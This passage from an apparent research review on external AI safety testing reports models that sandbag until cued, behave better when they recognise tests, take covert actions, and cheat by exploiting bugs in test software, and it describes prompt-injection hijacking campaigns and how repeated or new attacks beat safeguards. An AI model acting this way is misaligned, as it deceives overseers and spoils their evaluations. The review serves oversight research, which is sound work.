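- The investigator often left tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it.
- Noisy tools drew it away from questions that would have worked.
- It sometimes saw good evidence and failed to understand it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

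The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. On the hardest models, though, not even the good tools beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A white-box tool can also get credit for revealing something that a tester could have learned by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what the tool adds from what asking reveals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a convincing but false explanation, and some learned to give none. An investigator saw ten decisions and then had to predict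 others.

Zhong and colleagues first prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the decisions the investigator has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. The gain in the best possible accuracy from having W is at most

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If the model explains itself fully and truthfully, I is zero and the tool can't help, however good it is.

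When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable improvement. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest gains over the gradient methods. Because the experiment used simple rules and clearly labelled facts, the same tools seem unlikely to produce larger gains on a real model.

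### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these experiments used planted flaws, which may be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, and this can leave traces in the activations that a natural flaw would not leave.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give very small models harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a fixation on submarines. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still did far better on some versions than on others. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into one of the model's original training stages, and it often produced models that were harder for the tools to read. Models that had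 learned a quirk by copying another model's answers were generally harder still. Success with white-box tools in an auditing game may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers made the model.

Auditing games can also understate how well white-box tools work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw often damages the model in other ways, and that this damage can hide the flaw. They took 80 of the models from the Pando experiment and trained new versions with the same rules but less damage. The more general ability a new version had recovered, the more one common white-box tool tended to improve at revealing the rule. Simply marking down the white-box tools therefore doesn't correct the results of auditing games.

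A more direct approach is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from models answering real users' questions. In one example, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code because two variables had misleading names. When an investigator program changed the names, the error almost disappeared. The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

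Opus 4.8 made these predictions from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations, all of which had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with two other predictor models and after an overnight search for better ways to use the tools. The tools usually detected both the feature in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two as cause and effect.

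A black-box tester can answer the same question by changing the prompt and running the model again. A complete investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1 to $2. For behaviour that depends on something visible in the prompt, an outside team with little money and no view inside the model is therefore at little disadvantage. The study didn't cover steering or fine-tuning, so it is evidence against the value of reading activations but not against the value of deeper access in general.

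### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to study by changing the prompt alone, because testers can't be sure that any version looks real to the model. It also means that black-box results may show how the model behaves in tests but not in real use.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that outside testers now need deeper access for this reason. Its strongest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's model o3. When the researchers edited o3's reasoning to remove remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, and when they inserted such remarks, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Editing a model's reasoning may affect its behaviour in other ways, but the opposite effects of the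 two edits are reassuring.

More runs of the original test would only have made the 13.2% estimate more precise. If behaviour in real use is closer to the edited runs, the true rate is almost twice as high. The researchers could discover this only by editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to notice that a model is aware of being tested. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its activations detected signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. In a separate Anthropic result, a different tool detected such signs 16% of the time. These figures are less certain than the o3 results because nobody knows the correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried similar tools on questions whose answers they could check and got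 no benefit, which they regard as a warning about using such tools to detect test awareness.

Apollo's own figures don't support its broader claim that testers must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Suppose a model recognises the test in 6.5% of runs and behaves perfectly in those runs. If they are otherwise typical, the measured failure rate will be only 6.5% too low, for example 9.35% instead of 10%. The error becomes large when the model recognises most of the runs, or exactly the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave. Both are plausible in tests for scheming, which often have to stage a conspicuous opportunity to do wrong. They are less likely when testers replay ordinary conversations, as OpenAI does.

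Apollo's requests include access to the full chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, activations, and any steering methods the developer uses in its own tests. As a testing organisation, Apollo would benefit from this access. Of these requests, fine-tuning has the best experimental evidence for finding hidden abilities, because it exposed Cedar when weeks of prompting and reading had not. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist the training, or perform well only on the tasks it was trained on.

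The evidence that access to activations helps testers is mixed. Probes pointed to Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the team that had them couldn't tell which alarm was true. Steering has shown some promise. When Anthropic suppressed the signals linked to evaluation awareness in two of its models, it saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. But steering towards honesty in AuditBench produced false admissions, so testers also need to check that the steering didn't cause the misbehaviour.

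None of the auditing games described here used a model that behaved well because it recognised a test. Cedar and Oak held back unless they received a cue, which imitates the effect without the recognition. A much better test of Apollo's argument would use models that can tell tests from ordinary use, and would limit some teams to black-box access.

### Deeper access with too little time

Outside testers often get a model for only a short period and may not have time to use deeper access. Using that access only partly can even mislead them, as it did with Oak. The AISI team suspected Oak of sandbagging before the team was allowed to fine-tune it. The team then trained Oak on tasks other than the hacking exercises, saw no improvement in its hacking scores and concluded that the model was probably normal. It ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises themselves, the only test on which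 Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking example, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

Some tools are also too slow to build in a short engagement. The same team left out sparse autoencoders because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of white-box tools too long and noisy for their investigator, so they had to develop several stages of filtering. They developed these filters on 12 models set aside for the purpose, and an outside tester with a single unreleased model doesn't have such a set.

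More time doesn't guarantee success either. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 people who had full records of research projects. The chance that an auditor rated a sabotaged project as more suspicious than an honest one rose from 51% after 30 minutes to 59% after 90, but this gain could be due to luck.

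The objection is weaker for fine-tuning. The AISI team needed one correct answer per test and no theory of how the model worked, and fine-tuning reversed its verdict on Cedar within its 80 hours. A small team still needs the computing equipment, or a developer that runs the training for it. Teams can do much of the other work before the testing window opens. The AISI team developed most of its methods before it received the models, which is when its 80 hours began. A developer could save outsiders more time by sharing the probes and steering methods its staff have already built for the model, although the outsiders would then share any blind spots in those tools.

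## Experiments on effort: attempts, computing power and number of testers

Outside testers seldom decide how much of a model they can see, but they have more control over how much effort they put in. They can design new tests instead of reusing old ones, repeat each test, let the model work for longer or bring in more people. Several studies kept the model the same and varied one of these. More effort usually exposed more failures, but some kinds helped far more than others.

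### New attacks and repeated attacks

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports one of the largest effects. The tests measured hijacking, in which an AI agent carries out instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. The agent resisted known attacks fairly well, with the best of them succeeding 11% of the time.

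CAISI and red-teamers from AISI then developed new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings that they weren't designed for. A tester who ran only the known attacks would have reported a hijacking rate about a seventh as high.

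CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately. It chose five harmful tasks on which a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. Making each attempt 25 times raised the average to 80%. This was a much smaller gain than the new attacks had produced, although the two comparisons used different tasks, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

The 80% is also much lower than it would be if the attempts were independent. With a 57% chance each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. In some cases the model must have resisted the same attack almost every time, and a tester would need a different attack to get any further.

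The table compares this result with figures for newer models from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The last column shows what the same number of independent attempts would achieve.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
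| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

A tester who makes one attempt at each scenario will measure a success rate far below what a persistent attacker would achieve. The only reliable way to learn what 100 attempts would achieve is to make a good number of them. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt would imply near-certain success within 100, but the measured rate was 63%.

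The rows come from different tests, so they don't show how fast models have improved. Results also depend heavily on the setting. The same report on Opus 4.6 recorded no successes in 200 attempts when the model was writing code.

Independent figures for the newest models are similar to Anthropic's. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for developers, launched a public tracker in December 2026 and says it pays for these tests itself. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

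Low scores like these deserve some caution. The attacks in Anthropic's comparison came from an earlier competition, so they weren't designed for Opus 5. In that respect, the 2.0% is more like CAISI's 11% than its 81%.

### Letting the model work for longer

In tests of dangerous abilities, effort often means computing power. Testers limit the total number of tokens a model may read and write on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking exercises that AISI and Irregular ran with unusually high limits, which in AISI's tests reached 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released since November 2025 benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget, while older models gained less.

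Success rose by about the same amount each time AISI doubled the token budget. For about 8% of the exercises, models succeeded only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI published most of the success rates as curves, without exact figures. Its example of a model that goes from 5% success at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million is hypothetical.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports measured 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes four times out of five. For the best models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

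Had the curve flattened by then? McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured its slope at the largest budget they tried. If y(B) is the percentage of tasks solved with budget B, the slope is

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

which is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase would add at that rate. They called a curve flat if g was below 1. On 71 hacking exercises, none of the ten models had a flat curve at 50 million tokens.

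They also used a longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it could do little of the exercise and Claude Mythos Preview because it could already do most of it.

A tester with a tenth of AISI's budget would have had 5 million tokens per attempt on the shorter exercises and missed the 8% that needed more than 10 million, plus any that needed between 5 and 10 million. If the time horizon grows by a constant factor with each doubling of the budget, the tester would have estimated it at about 3 hours instead of 14. On The Last Ones, the tester would have had 10 million tokens per attempt, and no model finished that exercise with fewer than 30 million. The tester would have concluded that no model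 could carry out the whole attack, although a version of Mythos Preview could.

Across hacking and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the most worrying ones. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may be too low for this year's.

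However, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter hacking exercises with only 2.5 million tokens. A low budget would have hidden little there, because the exercises had become too easy. The longest one takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the set.

Outside hacking, the effect varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that testers normally use with much larger ones:

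- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. They used only 12 problems, and the gain differed widely between models.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. The usual budget was already generous.
- On HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added 0.3 points.

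An outside team with little money would have got almost the right answer on HealthBench. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. But a small team can't know in advance whether extra computing power will help on its test, so it has to try at least a few larger budgets to see whether the score is still rising.

### Public competitions

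Public contests increase effort by adding people. An early large contest took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, where visitors took short turns attacking chatbots. Contests now run online for weeks and often target agents. Gray Swan, which runs a hijacking contest, says its red-teaming community has more than 23,000 members. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of that contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

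*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest of late 2025. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prizes came to $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attack, excluding the organisers' time and the cost of running the models.

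For each model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts and didn't level off. This may be compatible with Böhme and Falk's finding that discovering new software faults takes exponentially more effort, because they counted only new faults, while the contest counted every successful attack except exact duplicates. Someone who changed a few words of a working attack could score again. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a related warning from research that a larger collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Agents trained on more attacks even became easier to hijack.

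The number of scenarios in which a model failed is a better measure of distinct findings. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts. A team making a tenth as many attempts could expect about six successes, in at most about six scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37 scenarios, and a tenth of the attempts on it would still have produced more than 160 successes, probably enough to cover most of the scenarios. A small effort can therefore show that a model is weak, but it misses many of the scenarios in which a strong model fails.

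Small teams may also stop before successes become more frequent. On several models, successes came faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants may have found an effective approach by then and reused it.

The size of the crowd may matter less than who is in it, because a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. When the researchers grouped nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, they found five main groups, four of which each had a single author. One group worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Near-identical attacks are likely to share an author, so this method somewhat exaggerates the role of individuals. Even so, part of a crowd's value is probably the chance that it includes a few very good attackers, so an outside organisation that already employs one has less need of a crowd.

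### Many short efforts or a few long ones

None of these contests gave a crowd and a small team the same total number of hours, so they don't show which finds more. Real tests use both crowds and small teams. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 outside testers spent 5,000 hours on GPT-5, or about 12 hours each. Ten people working full time would take about twelve weeks to put in the same hours. In AISI's sandbagging game, about four people had 60 hours each, and they still ran out of time for the test that would have exposed Oak.

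Experiments on models by McFadyen and colleagues offer a partial analogy. They compared spending a fixed number of tokens on one long attempt with dividing it among several short ones. Dividing the tokens worked best for questions that the model answered without tools, and worst for tasks in which each step builds on the last, such as repairing a large program. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 3 million tokens each would all fail, although one attempt with 30 million might succeed.

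If people are similar, a crowd of testers with a few hours each is well suited to finding single requests that get past a safeguard, but not to finding failures that appear only after days of preparation or that a tester can recognise only after learning how the model normally behaves. The hijacking contest tested the first kind of failure, since each attack was one piece of text and the agent responded in a single turn. Its results are weak evidence for using crowds to look for scheming or sandbagging.

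### Elicitation as labour

A team can easily set a higher token limit if it has the money and its account allows it, but other elicitation takes staff time. For their longest runs, McFadyen and colleagues needed software that summarised a model's earlier work when it had used up its working memory, and a second model to stop the run when the first kept giving the same answer. Before CAISI's staff could properly use a public set of hijacking tests, they spent several days fixing faults, making the tests run more efficiently and adding tasks for risks the set didn't cover.

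General improvements to a test set-up, such as letting a model submit more than one answer, carry over well to new models. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set-up that allowed this for all the models in their main experiment. Across five benchmarks, the extra answers raised scores by 6 to 17 percentage points over the first answer. On two of the benchmarks, three answers were enough for 90% of the gain. Any team can copy this with very little work.

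Some of these gains depend on help that a real user might not have. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when the test software gave it feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback. Both figures count a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. Such feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking for help with a dangerous experiment may not know which of five answers to trust.

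CAISI's comparison of known and new attacks showed that attacks carry over much less well. CAISI doesn't say how many people worked on the new attacks or for how long, so readers can't calculate the gain per hour.

Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 attacks that had succeeded during the contest against every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model, and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

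Teams with little access to closed models can most easily practise on open ones, which anyone can run without permission or a deadline. But a team that prepares its attacks on open models may learn almost nothing about the strongest closed model when it gets to test one. It would do better to practise on the most resistant model it can reach, such as the developer's previous release.

Developers face the same problem when they release a model. In earlier system cards, Anthropic reported results from live contests in which people attacked its latest model directly. When it published the system card for Opus 5, the contest for that model was still being set up. The results ready in time came mostly from existing attacks and tools.

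### What the computing costs

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running models on three benchmarks, in science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and wrote far more before answering. The range for the best models is uncertain because few models set records in that period.

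Outside safety testers mostly need to test the newest models, so the rising cost is the one that affects them. After a year, a team with a fixed budget can afford between a third and an eighteenth as many runs of the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single run of the programming benchmark cost thousands of dollars on some models. They warn that such costs burden small academic groups, particularly those that want to compare several models.

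Agent tests can still be affordable. With the limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 exercises would cost about $3,550 per model. Cutting the token limit to a tenth would save at most about $3,200, very little compared with the salary of anyone qualified to interpret the results. A small organisation therefore has no good financial reason to use a low limit for tests of this size.

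Cost becomes a serious obstacle with longer tasks. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person a week needs billions of tokens. At $60 for 50 million tokens, near the top of AISI's range, one attempt with a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost about $426,000, more than twice the grant Apart Research received for six months of work on manipulation. Testers would then have to repeat the test for other checkpoints, or for versions with and without safeguards.

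To reduce spending, AISI and Irregular suggest comparing the cost per success at several token limits. This is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very low limit almost nothing succeeds, and with a very high one most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong, so the limit with the lowest cost per success lies in between. That limit is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal, but it isn't necessarily high enough to show the most a model can do. AISI is also trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, which would help small teams more than large ones if it worked.

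### Automated attackers

Software can now do part of a red team's work. Gray Swan sells a tool called Shade that writes attacks and uses the results to improve. Anthropic used it to test Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. When the model could reason before acting and had no additional safeguards, only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

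A person who tried each scenario once would have had about an 80% chance of finding no failures. With 20 attempts at each, a tester could expect to find failures in about four of the 13 scenarios, or fewer if most of the successful attempts came from a few scenarios. The full test took 8,000 attempts, compared with the 12,000 that the contest's participants made on Opus 4.5. A small team with a tool like this can therefore test on a similar scale to a crowd, which narrows the gap with developers.

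However, developers have the same tools and can do more with them. Anthropic's version of the attacker was trained on earlier models before it was tested on Opus 5. That may partly explain its low success rate, since it had succeeded in 7% of attempts on the previous model, Opus 4.8. Retraining the attacker on the new model would be a stronger test. A developer can do this for weeks before release, on as many checkpoints as it wants, while an outside team has to fit it into the testing window and either pay for each attempt or ask for free access.

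Developers also get better material to train on than independent teams do. After the 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full collection to AISI and CAISI. They published 95 attacks on Qwen, none of which had worked on any closed model. Independent teams can ask the organisers to run the larger benchmark for them, but can't freely use it to build an attacker.

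A developer's advantage over outside testers grows more slowly than its computing budget, at least on AISI's hacking exercises. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the success rate, a developer with ten times as much computing as an outside tester is only a little over three doublings ahead. That lead stays the same if both double their budgets. But newer models gain more from each doubling, so the same lead may produce a larger difference in success rates with each release.

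Anthropic also tested its models in 129 web-browsing scenarios, using attacks by professional red-teamers. Mythos 5 failed in 71 of them without safeguards. Shade, an automated attacker, had broken the same model in 8 of 40 coding scenarios. The settings are too different to show that the people were better attackers, but the results suggest that a model's success against an automated attacker in one setting is weak evidence of how it will do against human attackers in another. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browsing attacks on Mythos 5 worked.

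Outside teams probably gain most from such a tool when it does routine checks and frees their few experts to try kinds of attack it hasn't learned.

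## How long outside testers get, and what changes when they get longer

Outside testers usually get between a few days and a few weeks with a model, and retraining an automated attacker, raising a token limit and fine-tuning the model all take up some of that time. No experiment seems to have compared teams given short and long access to the same model. The evidence comes from the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed, what testers say they had to leave out, and an investigation at OpenAI that began as a two-day visit and grew to six days.

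### Documented testing windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists many testing windows and quotes system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so table rows that rest on this list alone are less certain than the others. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

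The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, reports the longest continuous access that each company gave any outside tester before release. These figures come largely from the companies' own survey answers. The GPT-4 figure comes from a Financial Times report, as cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. METR (2026) describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the table, but not how long that access lasted.

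| Model and release | Tester | Window | Access and stated limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Not named | Up to six months | Not given | Windows Central |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box | miclchen |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | Several checkpoints | miclchen |
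| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 12 days for the smaller o1-mini | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week | Not given | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, or "only three weeks" | Not given | miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed outside groups | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Black-box, filters off, capped use | Future of Life Institute |
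| Grok-4 (2025) | Unnamed outside groups | Over 5 weeks | A version without safety training or filters, capped use | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | Early checkpoints, with the model's reasoning | miclchen, Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo | Under a week | An early checkpoint | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Not given | miclchen |
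| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | CAISI's week included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI; CAISI; Apollo | 3 working days; one week; not stated | Two checkpoints for Apollo | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated | Versions with and without guardrails, with reasoning | METR |

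Outside testers' time with models has risen and fallen rather than shrinking steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. The much longer figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o seem to describe whole testing programmes, so comparing them with one organisation's access to one checkpoint would be misleading.

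Most of these figures count calendar days, and none gives the number of testers or the hours they worked. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, some outside groups worked full-time and others worked one to three days a week. For o3, OpenAI and METR give different lengths for the same work. GPT-4o had the second-longest window in the table, but Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test it before launch. Both could be true if outside testers spent months on early versions and OpenAI's staff had only days to test the final version.

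Many testing windows are also missing from the table. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of the terms of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and miclchen left out models whose developers reported outside tests without saying how long the tests took. If developers are more willing to publish long windows, the typical window is shorter than the typical one in the table.

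Comparing findings from long and short windows could also mislead because a developer may give testers more time with a model that is a big step forward or that already worries its staff. Such a model probably has more failures to find, so testers could find more in a long window even if the extra time made no difference.

### What testers leave out

Charnock and colleagues say that testers with one to three weeks can use basic prompting and red-teaming and run existing tests, which is often enough to find only obvious weaknesses. Testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build special software or repeat tests that went wrong in that time. The paper bases this on published reports and discussions with experts, and doesn't measure how many failures the shorter windows missed. It also assumes that a longer window means more hours of expert work, which is true only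 if the tester has staff to use the extra time.

METR had three weeks with GPT-5, less than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most tests. The longest testing periods at Google and xAI may have met that standard. AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6. Under its three-tier scheme, the automated tests alone would fill most of that time. AISI may have planned its work on Opus 4.6 differently, but three days would have left almost no time to investigate unexpected results.

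Apollo Research stopped testing the same model before it reached a verdict. Anthropic gave it one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest, according to miclchen. According to the system card, as miclchen quotes it, Apollo chose not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop.

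The difficulty was evaluation awareness. A commentary, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Another commentary, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, reports that Apollo could get no meaningful results because the model's awareness was too high. Repeating Apollo's existing tests would have been quick but uninformative. New tests might have worked, but nobody knows how long it would take to write ones this model doesn't recognise.

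Apollo's decision was probably better for readers than a clean result they could not have trusted, but it left the system card without a formal assessment from a leading specialist in scheming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, who had full access to the model, did run audits while suppressing its internal signs of evaluation awareness.

METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by exploiting bugs in the test software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

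- If cheating counted as failure, the horizon was about 11 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, it was more than 270 hours.
- If METR discarded the runs with cheating, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR considers none of these figures robust. It thinks the wording of the tasks affects how much a model cheats, so with more time it could perhaps have reworded the tasks and run them again. METR's other main doubt has little to do with the length of the window. If future models show fewer signs of misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle this, because settling it requires deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

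Longer testing periods have sometimes come with better access, so their effects are hard to separate. During its three weeks with GPT-5, METR could also use AI to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and METR detected many cases of cheating. METR might have learned more in one week with the reasoning than in three weeks without it.

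### What testers told the press

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, and the cuts affected both staff and other groups that assess the models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers now had days, sometimes less than a week, and one current tester called this "reckless".

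The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days to evaluate o3. This is hard to reconcile with the 15 days or three weeks in the table. Perhaps METR got more time than others, or the newspaper's sources were describing tests of a late version.

GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only two months in, a person familiar with the testing said, according to Windows Central's summary of the report. No testing period in the table since GPT-4o is known to have lasted that long. If the testers needed those two months to learn how to bring out the capabilities, a two-week test would have missed them. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and the summary doesn't explain the delay. The testers may not have looked for those capabilities until the second month, or they may have received a more capable version of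 the model by then. They were also working with an unfamiliar kind of system, and later teams may need less time because they could start with the methods these testers developed.

Testers made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't name the models or give the number of testers who reported this. Researchers also said they often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time available.

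A low limit on tokens per minute can matter more than a short testing window. AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of one million tokens a minute, one tester would need about 12 days of non-stop running to use that many, and five testers sharing the limit equally would each need about two months. Doubling the limit would help such a tester as much as doubling the window, at least for automated tests.

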